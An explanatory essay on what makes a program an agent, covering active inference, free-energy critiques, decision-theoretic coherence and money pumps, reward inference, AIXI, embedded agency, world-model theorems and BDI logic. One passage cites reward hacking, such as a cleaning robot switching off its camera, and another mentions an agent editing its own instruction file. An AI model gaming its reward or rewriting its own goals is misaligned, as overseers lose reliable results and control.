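A program that maximised its expected number of wins would choose A if it had only one play, because it would have no later play in which to use what it learned from B. With two plays, it would start with B. A win would raise the chance of winning on B again to 0.82, and after a loss the program could switch to A. The expected number of wins is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.82) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.21, compared with 1.20 for playing A twice. Over ten plays, using the first result to choose between B and A in the same way, then staying with that machine,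 gives 6.89 wins on average, compared with 6 for always playing A.

A reward maximiser can therefore explore without a separate term for information, because what it learns leads to later wins. Expected free energy gives information a value even when the program cannot use it. Suppose a third button always loses but displays a new ten-bit number each time, and the model treats this number as part of the hidden state. If the program has no preference among displays, the information gain is 6.93 nats and the button's score is about −5.3, leaving out a constant that all three buttons share, so the program will press it on every play.

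A fixed value for information is easy to calculate. A perfect reward maximiser has to consider everything it might learn and how it would respond, which soon becomes impractical. A program that minimises expected free energy can explore usefully while looking only one step ahead.

### Does the formula follow from the principle?

Supporters often argue that a system that minimises variational free energy must expect to keep doing so, and must therefore choose actions that minimise it in the future. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) points out that this argument requires a definition of future variational free energy. Expected free energy is not the natural definition, because it compares the model with the program's beliefs before an observation, whereas variational free energy uses its beliefs afterwards.

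If beliefs after the observation are used instead, the result is what Millidge and colleagues call the free energy of the future. It is an upper bound on the expected surprisal of the observations under the program's preferences, which is what the principle seems to require. They show that

expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

The drive to explore therefore comes from subtracting an extra term. The paper adds that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, though this depends on how the preferences enter the model. In the slot-machine example, it gives information no weight.

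Millidge and colleagues also propose an alternative, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the program's predictions diverge from its preferences. It reduces to ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so a program can use the same quantity for perception and planning. The three quantities do not agree about the slot machines:

| Quantity to minimise | Machine A | Machine B | Choice |
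|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 0.78 | 0.55 | B |
| Free energy of the future | 0.78 | 0.92 | A |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.10 | 0.22 | A |

Millidge and colleagues expected their alternative to explore as expected free energy does, because it contains the same information gain. But it also favours outcomes that stay unpredictable when the hidden state is known, which favours A. Oddly, a program that uses it and has a preference of 0.8 for winning would also choose a machine that wins exactly 80 per cent of the time over one that always wins, because it acts to match its preferences rather than exceed them.

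*A free energy principle for a particular physics* instead derives expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprisal of a system's future state. The derivation relies on a nonequilibrium steady state, and a program that plays once and halts does not have one in any useful sense. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* agrees with Millidge and colleagues that expected free energy is not the expected value of a variational free energy. It notes that researchers generally adopt the formula as a definition because its two terms are easy to interpret.

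*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) partly closes this gap. It shows that a program can plan by expected free energy while minimising only variational free energy, if its designer adds "epistemic priors" to the model. The resulting quantity also includes a penalty for changing beliefs. This connects planning with inference, but the program's preference for information now comes from the added priors.

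*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) compares four formulations of expected free energy that the literature often treats as equivalent. If preferences concern hidden states, expected free energy has a mathematical justification, but only two of the formulations follow from it. If preferences concern observations, all four follow from a starting definition that nobody has rigorously justified.

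Deriving all four also restricts which preferences a program may have. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor correctly identifies which of two hidden states is current 60 per cent of the time. A program might prefer to get one reading 80 per cent of the time, but even if the corresponding state were certain, that reading would appear only 60 per cent of the time. Producing the preferred readings would require state probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible. A program can still plan with such preferences, but it cannot translate them into preferences over states.

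Champion and colleagues also discuss a 2023 derivation by Friston and others that does link the formulations to the principle. It applies to systems with almost no random fluctuations, where an observation reveals the state nearly perfectly. Software can easily meet this condition, for example when a planner reads its exact position from memory. The machine B example does not meet it, because one play does not reveal what kind of machine B is.

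Active inference may still be a good algorithm. Its calculations are well defined for any program with a suitable model and do not require a steady state or a Markov blanket. But a program's choice of B does not confirm the free energy principle, because that choice depends on a term that designers added.

### Defining agency through active inference

Two 2026 proposals use active inference to define an agent. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require a system to act on beliefs and desires, to act coherently given its model of the world, and to have internal states to which an observer can trace its actions. A POMDP with preferences and expected free energy can meet all three. The slot-machine program does, since anyone can trace its choice of B to the stored probabilities.

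Wilson and colleagues use empowerment to measure degrees of agency. In a simulated T-shaped maze, they produced cases of zero, intermediate and high agency by changing the structure of the program's model. Their version of empowerment uses the observations that the program anticipates, so programs in the same position can score differently. However, a program with a mistaken model could score highly even after someone had disconnected its controls.

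*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines an agent as a self-sustaining system that balances curiosity and empowerment. Its formula is a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment, and a third term for any other objectives the system has acquired. Kapelko argues that curiosity and empowerment cover the goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources and preserving oneself, and found no such goal that the two could not describe.

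Kapelko's definition departs from active inference by replacing preferences with empowerment. Kapelko does not count a system as acting as an agent when its behaviour affects neither curiosity nor empowerment. A grid-world planner that takes a known route into a corner learns nothing and loses options, so the definition fits poorly with one of the clearest computational examples of pursuing a goal. The formula also needs correcting, because Kapelko says that agents minimise the sum, which would reduce empowerment unless its weight were negative. Kapelko acknowledges that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

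### Simulating a system that minimises variational free energy

Running active inference is neither necessary nor sufficient for falling under the free energy principle. In *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese consider two pendulums that hang from the same beam and come to swing in step. Because each pendulum's motion depends on the other's, an observer can describe each as inferring what the other is doing. Kiverstein and his colleagues call this "mere" active inference, since the pendulums cannot change their situation. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions by their expected free energy, as the slot-machine program does.

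Running this program does not turn a computer into the system the program describes. If the principle applied to a laptop, the laptop's physical states would count as having beliefs about the laptop's surroundings, such as the air. The program's belief about machine B is instead a number in memory that the code uses in a certain way.

The philosopher Wanja Wiese turned this difference into four conditions. Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, is asking what could distinguish a conscious system from a simulation of one, not what makes something an agent. Wiese argues that conscious organisms to which the principle applies meet all four conditions, while conventional computers, which keep their processor and memory separate, do not:

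| Condition | What it requires | Why a conventional computer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The hardware strongly constrains the computations | The same program can run on many machines |
| Energy | The computations use relatively little energy | A simulation needs far more energy than an organism, whose computations come with staying alive |
| Causal flow | The physical states influence one another in the same pattern as the states in the computation | Numbers in memory influence one another only through the processor |
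| Existence | The system continues to exist partly because of the computations | The memory and processor exist whatever the program computes |

Wiese does not think all four conditions are necessary for consciousness. Different animals have very different bodies, and efficiency may be useful without being essential. The existence condition may be too strong, since it would rule out conscious beings in a virtual world. Wiese considers causal flow the most plausible requirement, but admits there is no decisive argument for it.

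Wiese argues partly from a thought experiment about silicon brains. If engineers replaced every neuron in a brain with a chip, they could in principle disconnect the silicon brain from one body and connect it to another. They could not do this with a brain simulated on a conventional computer that also simulates its surroundings, because no separate piece of hardware corresponds to the brain, though they could copy the program into a robot.

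We have to judge the conditions again for agency. The implementation condition excludes purely computational agents almost by definition, so anyone who applies it has to argue that agency depends on the hardware. The energy condition adds little, since the planner chose the same moves on the desktop and the phone.

Causal flow is more relevant, because an agent's beliefs should cause its actions. But they can do so through a processor. If an experimenter changes the program's probability that B is the good machine from 0.5 to 0.1, B's score rises from 0.55 to 1.21 and the program plays A instead. The choice depends on the belief, even though the processor carries out every step. Whether the belief causes the action directly may matter for consciousness, but it is hard to see why it would matter for choosing.

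The existence condition is the most directly relevant to agency. Autonomy theorists hold that norms come from self-maintenance. If they are right, the slot-machine program has no norms of its own, because it can lose every play and continue as before. Other theories allow an agent's goals to come from any source, and on those theories a program that fails this condition can still be an agent.

### Software that dies with its hardware

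Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for computation that cannot be separated from one particular piece of hardware. Ordinary software is "immortal" because anyone can copy a trained network's weights to another machine. Hinton imagined cheap chips that would each learn to use their own irregularities. The learned weights would be useless on any other chip, so the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. In return, a very large network might run on a few watts.

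Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, connect this idea to the free energy principle. They note that moving data between a processor and separate memory can take nearly 100 times as much energy as the calculations, which is a good reason to compute inside the memory. They also argue that variational and thermodynamic free energy share the same minima when a system's physical dynamics themselves perform the inference. This link does not hold for a conventional simulation of inference, because the simulation uses extra energy.

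Ororbia and Friston also claim that intelligent behaviour is tied to persisting in an environment that could end the system's existence. Hardware that is mortal in Hinton's sense cannot be copied, but it does not necessarily have to maintain itself. A chip with unique learned values could sit in a drawer for years without doing anything to preserve itself. Conversely, a program that anyone can copy might have to earn the money for the computers it runs on.

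Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, goes further and argues that simulated agents lack motivation of their own. In a living system, random physical fluctuations help produce beliefs and actions, but a digital computer suppresses them because they would corrupt its code. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire makes the message visible, but someone outside the sign arranged the letters, and any other light would work as well.

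A conventional program represents an even chance that B is the good machine by storing the number 0.5. In the hardware Kiefer has in mind, a physical component might instead spend half its time in each of two states, so that uncertainty in the hardware would be the agent's uncertainty. Kiefer holds that genuine agency requires cognition and thermodynamics to coincide in this way, and that the exact strength of a belief therefore cannot be separated from its physical basis.

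Kiefer sees evidence for this view in reward hacking, where a program raises its reward in ways its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might turn off its camera so that it sees no mess. People can also pursue pleasure destructively, but Kiefer argues that they can change what drives them, for instance by changing their habits. A program might rewrite its reward function, but its current reward function would govern that decision, and the basic rules of the simulation would stay fixed.

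This identifies a real limitation of many programs, but it does not show that physical noise would remove it. A person who quits smoking also decides based on present motives and cannot change the laws of physics. Random fluctuations can change a system without giving it a reason to change. Kiefer also treats agency as roughly coextensive with life, and defines life broadly enough to include fire. The account may describe something living things share, but it does not separate agents from other physical processes.

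### Meaning and history

Kiverstein and colleagues attribute the problem to meaning rather than noise. An animal finds food relevant because it needs to eat, whereas a designer tells an active inference program which outcomes to prefer. Most such programs also start with a list of possible action sequences, so they don't have to recognise which few of countless possible actions deserve consideration, which is a difficult part of acting in the real world.

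Their solution is to build agents whose norms come from self-sustaining habits. They think adaptive active inference could provide the mathematics, and they cite a simulated bacterium that learned to move towards food by minimising expected free energy. However, they knew of no formal model yet of the self-sustaining agents they propose. The slot-machine program has no self-sustaining habits, because its preference for winning stays at 0.8 however often it plays.

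In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer doubt that the mathematics is suitable. They defend the enactive approach, on which organisms bring meaning into their world through their own activity. In their view, an agent can acquire new variables and new ways of interacting with its surroundings as it develops, and can even change the rules that govern the interaction. For example, a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly gains wings and loses most of its old behaviour. Describing an agent as a steady state over a fixed set of states leaves out this history.

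They also deny that a Markov blanket can replace the process by which an organism separates itself from its surroundings. A blanket is a statistical division, whereas a cell physically produces its own boundary. They compare the principle with Ashby's 1962 idea that once any system with fixed laws has settled down, if an observer calls one part the "organism" and the rest the "environment", the organism will appear remarkably good at surviving.

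Di Paolo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the two approaches incompatible, and accept that active inference models can be useful for particular data. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system need not settle into one pattern. It could keep forming and abandoning temporary patterns, and so have a history, while still returning to similar states on average. This may answer the objection about settling into one pattern, but it does not explain how entirely new variables would appear.

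The objection applies to standard active inference programs even if they have no steady state, because a POMDP normally lists every state and action in advance. A programmer can add a rule that creates new states when the old ones predict poorly. But as with habits in software, it is hard to settle whether the program is then developing or only following a larger fixed rule.

### The functionalist reply

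Functionalists hold that something is a belief, a preference or a choice because of the role it plays, regardless of its material. Suppose one robot runs the slot-machine program on a conventional chip, and a second runs it on a chip that computes inside its memory. Both assign even odds to the two versions of B and pull B's lever, and both would have pulled A's lever if they had believed B was probably bad. If the second robot chose B in order to learn about it, functionalists see no reason to deny that the first did too.

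Some activities can really take place inside a simulation. Wiese observes, for example, that two virtual players in a computer simulation can play a real game of chess. A common response is that a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet, but choosing seems closer to playing chess, because it means selecting one option over others based on beliefs and preferences. Once the computer's output controls a real lever, the choice also has ordinary physical effects.

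Identical actions alone would not be enough, since a table listing the right move for every situation could also produce them. The functionalist reply is stronger when both machines run the same program, so that the same beliefs and preferences produce the actions. It is then a good answer to the view that an agent's beliefs must act without a processor in between, or that its software must be impossible to copy.

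The functionalist argument is less effective against the enactive requirement of self-production. An organism repairs its own body, while a conventional computer running a model of that organism repairs only a simulated body. When a real component fails, the organism may replace it but the computer stops, so their effects are no longer the same. The functionalist can still say that the computer chose between the slot machines, but to say that it also maintained itself, they would have to count the simulated repairs as real.

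## What does decision theory need in order to call something an agent?

If choice depends on the roles of beliefs and preferences, a theory of agency could start from those roles and leave out the hardware. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences should guide choices, describes these roles mathematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses "agent" for anything, usually a person, that is capable of deliberation and action. Decision theory therefore mostly assumes that it is dealing with agents and describes how they should choose. To identify which programs are agents, it would also need a property that agents have and non-agents such as rocks lack.

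### Turning preferences into numbers

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
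| Independence | If X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and Z is better than the same gamble with Y in place of X |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse |

They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function u assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p(o) u(o). The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. Suppose a delivery program is indifferent between delivering a parcel tomorrow for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of delivering it today and a 10 per cent chance of losing it. If losing it has utility 0 and delivering it today has utility 1, delivering it tomorrow has utility 0.9.

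Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived them from preferences too. Savage's agent chooses between acts whose outcomes depend on facts it does not know. If it would rather win a prize when the left corridor is blocked than when the right one is, it must consider the left more likely to be blocked. If the agent can make enough comparisons of this kind and its preferences satisfy further axioms, those preferences determine a utility function and a probability for every event.

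Neither theorem mentions matter, energy or survival, so an outcome can be a square on a simulated board. Whether a program has preferences is less clear. Many economists treat preferences as dispositions to choose, and on that view any program that always picks one of two options automatically satisfies completeness. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, so they would want evidence that something inside the program plays this role.

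### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Suppose a program holds item A and 100 credits. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than the value of one credit. A broker offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging one credit each time. The program accepts all three offers, so it again holds A but has only 97 credits, and after 33 such rounds it has one credit left.

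A program that knew all the offers in advance could avoid this trap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a different sequence of offers that traps even this program. The broker first offers to end the trading and let the program keep A for one credit. If the program refuses, the broker offers B for A without a fee, and if it refuses again, C for A. Reasoning backwards, the program sees that it would take C at the last offer. The offer before that is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. This makes the opening offer a choice between B and A minus one credit. It prefers the latter, so it pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

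The argument requires that the program can lose something it prefers to keep, which need not be money. Gustafsson also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Repeated losses add up only if they last, and a program's losses may not, because an operator can restore it to an earlier state. If the saved state includes the balance, the program gets its 100 credits back and has lost nothing. If the balance is in an outside account, the loss remains, and the program will accept the same trades again because it has no memory of them.

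Decision theory also does not determine whether preferences belong to a program or to each running copy of it. Suppose three copies hold A, B and C and share one account. The broker gives C to the copy with A, A to the copy with B, and B to the copy with C, and charges one credit for each trade. Every copy now has an item it prefers to the one it gave up, but together they hold the same three items and have three fewer credits. If the preferences belong to the program, it has paid three credits for nothing, whereas if they belong to each copy separately, the broker has exploited nobody.

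An agent can also avoid a money pump by using its memory. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the assumption that a choice should depend only on the options still ahead. An agent that remembers having held A could refuse any trade that would complete the cycle of trades. Gustafsson argues that this kind of resolve has its own problems. But a program whose memory is wiped between trades cannot refuse trades on this basis, so it fits the assumption better than most people do.

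An agent may also want to go round in a circle. *A confusion about preference orderings* notes that the money-pump argument treats preferences as being about momentary states, whereas an agent may care about whole histories. A robot that patrols four rooms uses battery charge to return to where it started, but it prefers a history in which it has inspected every room. An observer who recorded only its location would mistake the patrol for a money pump.

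### Every policy maximises something

If utility can depend on the whole history, every deterministic program maximises some utility function. Let π(h) be the action that the program takes after history h. The proof needs two lines:

1. At every step, give 1 point if the action is π(h) and 0 points otherwise.
2. No policy can earn more than 1 point per step, and π always earns 1, so π maximises the total.

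Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) applies this construction to a robot that only twitches. It works equally well for a rock that only lies still, and even for the program that keeps paying the broker, if the program's utility function rewards exactly those payments. Maximising expected utility therefore cannot by itself distinguish agents from rocks.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content. As Shah explains, most of their axioms concern lotteries, while the construction uses only a program's actual choices. Someone who already knows the outcomes and their probabilities can find that a program's choices violate the axioms. The theorem also has more content if utility may depend only on the present state. Suppose a marker can stay on any square but keeps circling through four of them. Its circling maximises average utility only if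 the four squares are equally good and no reachable square is better.

Gustafsson restricts outcomes differently, treating two as distinct only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other. On this rule, "A minus one credit" and "A minus one credit, when I could have kept A" are the same outcome, so we can't defend the program by saying it wanted to pay. But someone must decide which differences are rational to care about, and a program's code does not determine this.

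### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has the same difficulty in practice. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, and ruling it out still leaves infinitely many reward functions that fit. Suppose the grid-world planner takes the shortest route to a corner and stays there. Its reward function could give 1 point for each step in the corner, 7 points for each step there, or a penalty for each step anywhere else.

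We can also choose any bounded function Φ on the squares and add this to the reward for each move:

γΦ(next square) − Φ(present square)

where γ is again the discount factor for later rewards. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, and only −Φ(starting square) remains. The planner cannot change its starting square, so its best route stays the same. The new rewards might pay it for approaching the middle of the board, yet it would still go to the corner.

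One remedy is to observe the agent in several environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the reward function can be fully determined only this way. For example, if a flag marks the corner, moving the flag shows whether the planner was heading for the flag or the square.

Another remedy is to prefer simple reward functions. A function that rewards the planner for obeying its own code has to contain that code, whereas "one point in the corner" can be written in one line. Shah expects, plausibly but without proof, that a program with an explicitly stored utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

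However, we cannot identify the planner's goal by simplicity alone, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018. The planner's moves fit a competent agent that wants to reach the corner, but they fit equally well an agent that wants to avoid the corner and always chooses the worst available move. The second description is almost as simple, since it adds only two minus signs. To reject it, we have to assume that the planner is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Statistical tests for goals also need an assumption of this kind.

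### Agents for every computable environment

The difficulty of inferring a goal disappears if the environment supplies one. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, first described in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that receives observations and numerical rewards and knows nothing else about its environment. It considers every program q that could be generating what it receives, and gives each a weight:

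weight of q = 2^(−length of q in bits)

If q does not reproduce everything AIXI has received so far, its weight is zero. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted total of future rewards, assuming it will keep choosing this way.

Suppose only two candidate programs remain and AIXI has one move left. A 10-bit program gives 1 point for going left, and a 13-bit program gives 5 points for going right. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one. The expected rewards are therefore 8/9 × 1 = 0.89 for left and 1/9 × 5 = 0.56 for right, so AIXI goes left. If an earlier observation had contradicted the shorter program, AIXI would go right.

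Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in 2007. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

summed over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. With matching definitions, AIXI has the highest possible score. No one can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

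Both definitions apply directly to computational agents, since the environments are programs. But the score measures breadth of ability, and even a program that always outputs 1 scores above zero, because some environments reward that. If the shortest such environment is 3 bits long, it contributes up to 1/8 to the score. A specialist that succeeds only in environments whose weights add up to 1/32 would score lower. The grid-world planner could therefore rank below a program that ignores its input. The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure each environment's length.

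### When the agent is part of the world

AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives observations from it, but the environment does not compute AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it is trying to change. Its examples are physical agents, but the same problems arise in a purely computational world. Engineers have built computers out of patterns in the Game of Life, so in principle the grid-world planner could itself be a pattern in the grid.

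An ordinary planner treats its environment as a function of its action, so it can try "left", then "right", and compare the results. A planner inside the grid can't do this so easily, because the update rule and the present cells already determine what it will do. If it will go left, it has to consider what would happen if a pattern exactly like itself went right, which never happens in any run of the grid from its present state. The planner may also be unsure what its own code will output, and this is uncertainty about a logical fact rather than about a hidden cell.

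The planner is also smaller than its world, so its model must leave things out. Suppose the grid has a million cells and the planner occupies 100,000 of them. The grid has 2^1,000,000 possible states and the planner only 2^100,000, so each state of the planner has to represent an average of 2^900,000 states of the grid. AIXI has a more extreme version of this problem. It is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of itself.

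Finally, the world can alter the planner. A stray glider might hit the pattern that stores its goal and change "top corner" to "bottom corner". The planner might also alter itself, as an LLM-driven agent can if it has permission to edit its instruction file. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent's parts can work against each other. Survival now matters in decision theory as a means to the planner's goal, because a planner destroyed by a glider will not reach the corner, whether or not it valued its own existence.

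In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tested one possible repair, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations together, as parts of one history. They proved that failures others had mostly asserted informally do occur within this mathematical framework, so predicting oneself as part of the world is not enough to solve the problem.

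### Costs counted in steps

Decision theory usually ignores the computation an agent needs to choose an action. In a computable version of AIXI, Hutter considered only programs up to l bits long and let each run for at most t steps per move. Choosing an action then takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, that is about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, or roughly 40 million years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

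Ortega and Braun penalize departures from a default policy, but steps and memory can also be counted directly. Unlike energy use, these are properties of the program and its run, so the same planner takes the same number of its own steps on a desktop and on a phone. The count still depends on what we treat as one step, which in software the instruction set usually defines.

Taking a step has a downside for an agent only if the agent can miss an opportunity by taking it. On the original board, time advances only when the planner moves, so it can think indefinitely. Inside the Game of Life, the planner and everything else update on the same clock. A glider travels 25 squares along a diagonal in 100 steps. If one is 25 squares away and the planner needs 200 steps to decide how to block it, it will decide too late. Limited resources therefore create real trade-offs in a world without energy,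 because the rule fixes how much an agent can compute before the world changes.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Savage's theorem lets us attribute beliefs to an agent, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that it may even be possible to fit beliefs and utilities to a policy that acts at random. They start instead from competence, which an observer can test, and ask what a competent agent must have learned.

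The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. It follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one square and then another, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

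They prove that anyone who can query this policy can estimate every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. Suppose that moving north from an icy square succeeds with probability 0.8. At depth 101, an agent with no failures gives an estimate within 0.06. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error could be as high as 0.18, but at depth 10,001 it would again be below 0.02.

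The method offers the agent bets. In a simple version, the agent must try the icy move ten times, and its first action commits it to a range for the number of successes. An optimal agent offered "at most 7" or "8 or more" chooses "8 or more", which has a 68 per cent chance. If it is offered "at most 8" or "9 or more", it chooses "at most 8", which has a 62 per cent chance. An observer who sees only these two choices can work out that P lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts narrow this estimate.

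The method fails when the agent's goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent with such goals need not reveal anything about the probabilities. To reach a square on the next move, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to get there, not how likely that action is to succeed.

They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the agents could see all of it.

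The theorem does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it. A lookup table with the right first move for every bet would pass the same test without predicting anything.

Later papers relaxed several assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, while requiring far fewer goals. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle partial observation by resetting the agent and probing it again, which is easy to do with a program. They recover a model of what the agent will observe.

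Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average. For a single bet, the share of success that an agent loses is

w × (difference between the two chances of success) / (larger chance)

where w is the probability that it chooses the worse side. In the bet on 8 or more successes, the chances are 0.68 and 0.32, so an agent that loses at most 5 per cent can choose wrongly no more than about 10 per cent of the time. If the two chances were nearly equal, it could choose wrongly all the time at little cost, and its choices would reveal very little. Nayebi also stresses that no such theorem can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test.

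A stronger criticism concerns the demand for competence at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth for a deterministic policy that is not optimal and looks only at the present state and the goal. For such agents, increasing n while keeping δ fixed cannot make the model as accurate as we like. The proof does not cover agents that remember their history, as goals with several stages normally require, and the original theorem still holds at any fixed depth.

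Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, with goals that depend only on that transition. For the icy move, at n = 100 and a failure rate of 5 per cent, their bound on the error is about 0.014, compared with 0.058 from the original formula. But their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. A tester can use it to certify what an agent knows about a transition the tester already understands, but not to discover an unknown one.

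The optimal policy for a single goal reveals much less about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment (2026)* considers an observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns which policy is optimal for a given reward. With N states and M actions, the observer gains exactly N log₂ M bits. On a board with 64 squares and five moves, that is about 149 bits, although describing an arbitrary environment of this size takes 20,160 probabilities.

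The grid-world planner has one fixed goal, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply to it. It may have no information about most of what could happen on its board, but it still compares routes and takes the best one. Competence at many goals is good evidence that a program has learned about its world, but a program can choose between alternatives without that competence.

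## What do logic-based accounts say about agents that are programs?

Decision theory is mostly about which option to choose, and less about sticking to a choice afterwards. Someone who has decided to catch the nine o'clock train normally stops comparing trains and starts looking for their keys. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions produce this kind of commitment, and that we cannot reduce them to beliefs and desires. Researchers in artificial intelligence then tried to state in logic what an agent with intentions must be like. Other logicians studied what it means for an agent to bring something about, and what programs can prove about one another. None of these theories mentions matter or energy, so their terms are easy to apply to software, although their assumptions sometimes don't fit it.

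### Intention as a goal that persists

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) defines intention in terms of belief and goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) sets out the definition in steps. An achievement goal is something the agent wants to be true later and believes is not true now. A persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An agent intends to do something if it has the persistent goal of having done it knowingly. The word "knowingly" rules out accidents. If a program intends to delete a file, but a bug deletes the file while the program is trying to copy it, the program has not carried out its intention.

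Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as a separate attitude alongside belief and desire, which is where the name BDI comes from. They represent each possible world as a tree with a single past and a branching future, where the branches are the agent's options. At any moment, the agent has three sets of such worlds:

- BEL(φ) holds if φ is true in every world the agent believes possible.
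- GOAL(φ) holds if φ is true in every world that fits its goals.
- INTEND(φ) holds if φ is true in every world it has committed itself to bringing about.

Each belief world must contain a goal world, which is the same tree with some branches removed. Each goal world must contain an intention world in the same way. An agent therefore cannot have a goal if it believes that no branch leads to that goal.

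The separate sets of worlds also let an agent intend an action without intending its side effects. A patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that fillings always hurt, without intending the pain. Rao and Georgeff's logic allows this because the goal worlds may include one with a painless filling, even if no belief world does. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, whatever the agent believes to be inevitable also counts as one of its goals.

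### Keeping and dropping an intention

Rao and Georgeff describe several degrees of commitment. A "single-minded" agent follows this rule:

INTEND(φ eventually) → INTEND(φ eventually) until [BEL(φ) or not BEL(φ is still possible)]

Suppose a program has to deliver a parcel to room 12 of a simulated building, which has a north door and a south door. At 9:00 it believes both doors are open, forms the intention to deliver the parcel, and heads for the north door. At 9:05 it finds the north door locked. It still believes it can get in through the south door, so it changes its route and keeps its intention. At 9:10 it finds that door locked too and learns that neither will open again. It no longer believes delivery is possible, so it drops the intention.

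An "open-minded" agent would also drop the intention if the customer cancelled the order, because delivery would no longer be one of its goals. A "blindly committed" agent would drop it only once it believed that the parcel had arrived. Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that every intention must end at some point, which rules out endless procrastination. Under this axiom, a blindly committed agent must eventually believe that it has delivered the parcel, even if both doors stay locked forever.

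### From the logic to running programs

Rao and Georgeff (1995) later describe beliefs, desires and intentions as a system's informational, motivational and deliberative states. A program can have all three if it has states that do these jobs. In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak, a programming language built on this idea. The programmer writes initial beliefs and a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a series of steps. For example, a plan might be triggered when the agent has a parcel for room 12, apply only if the agent believes the north door is open, and consist of going through that door and putting the parcel down. When a trigger occurs, the interpreter finds a plan whose condition fits the current beliefs and adds it to the agent's intentions. It then carries out one step of an intention, checks for new events and repeats.

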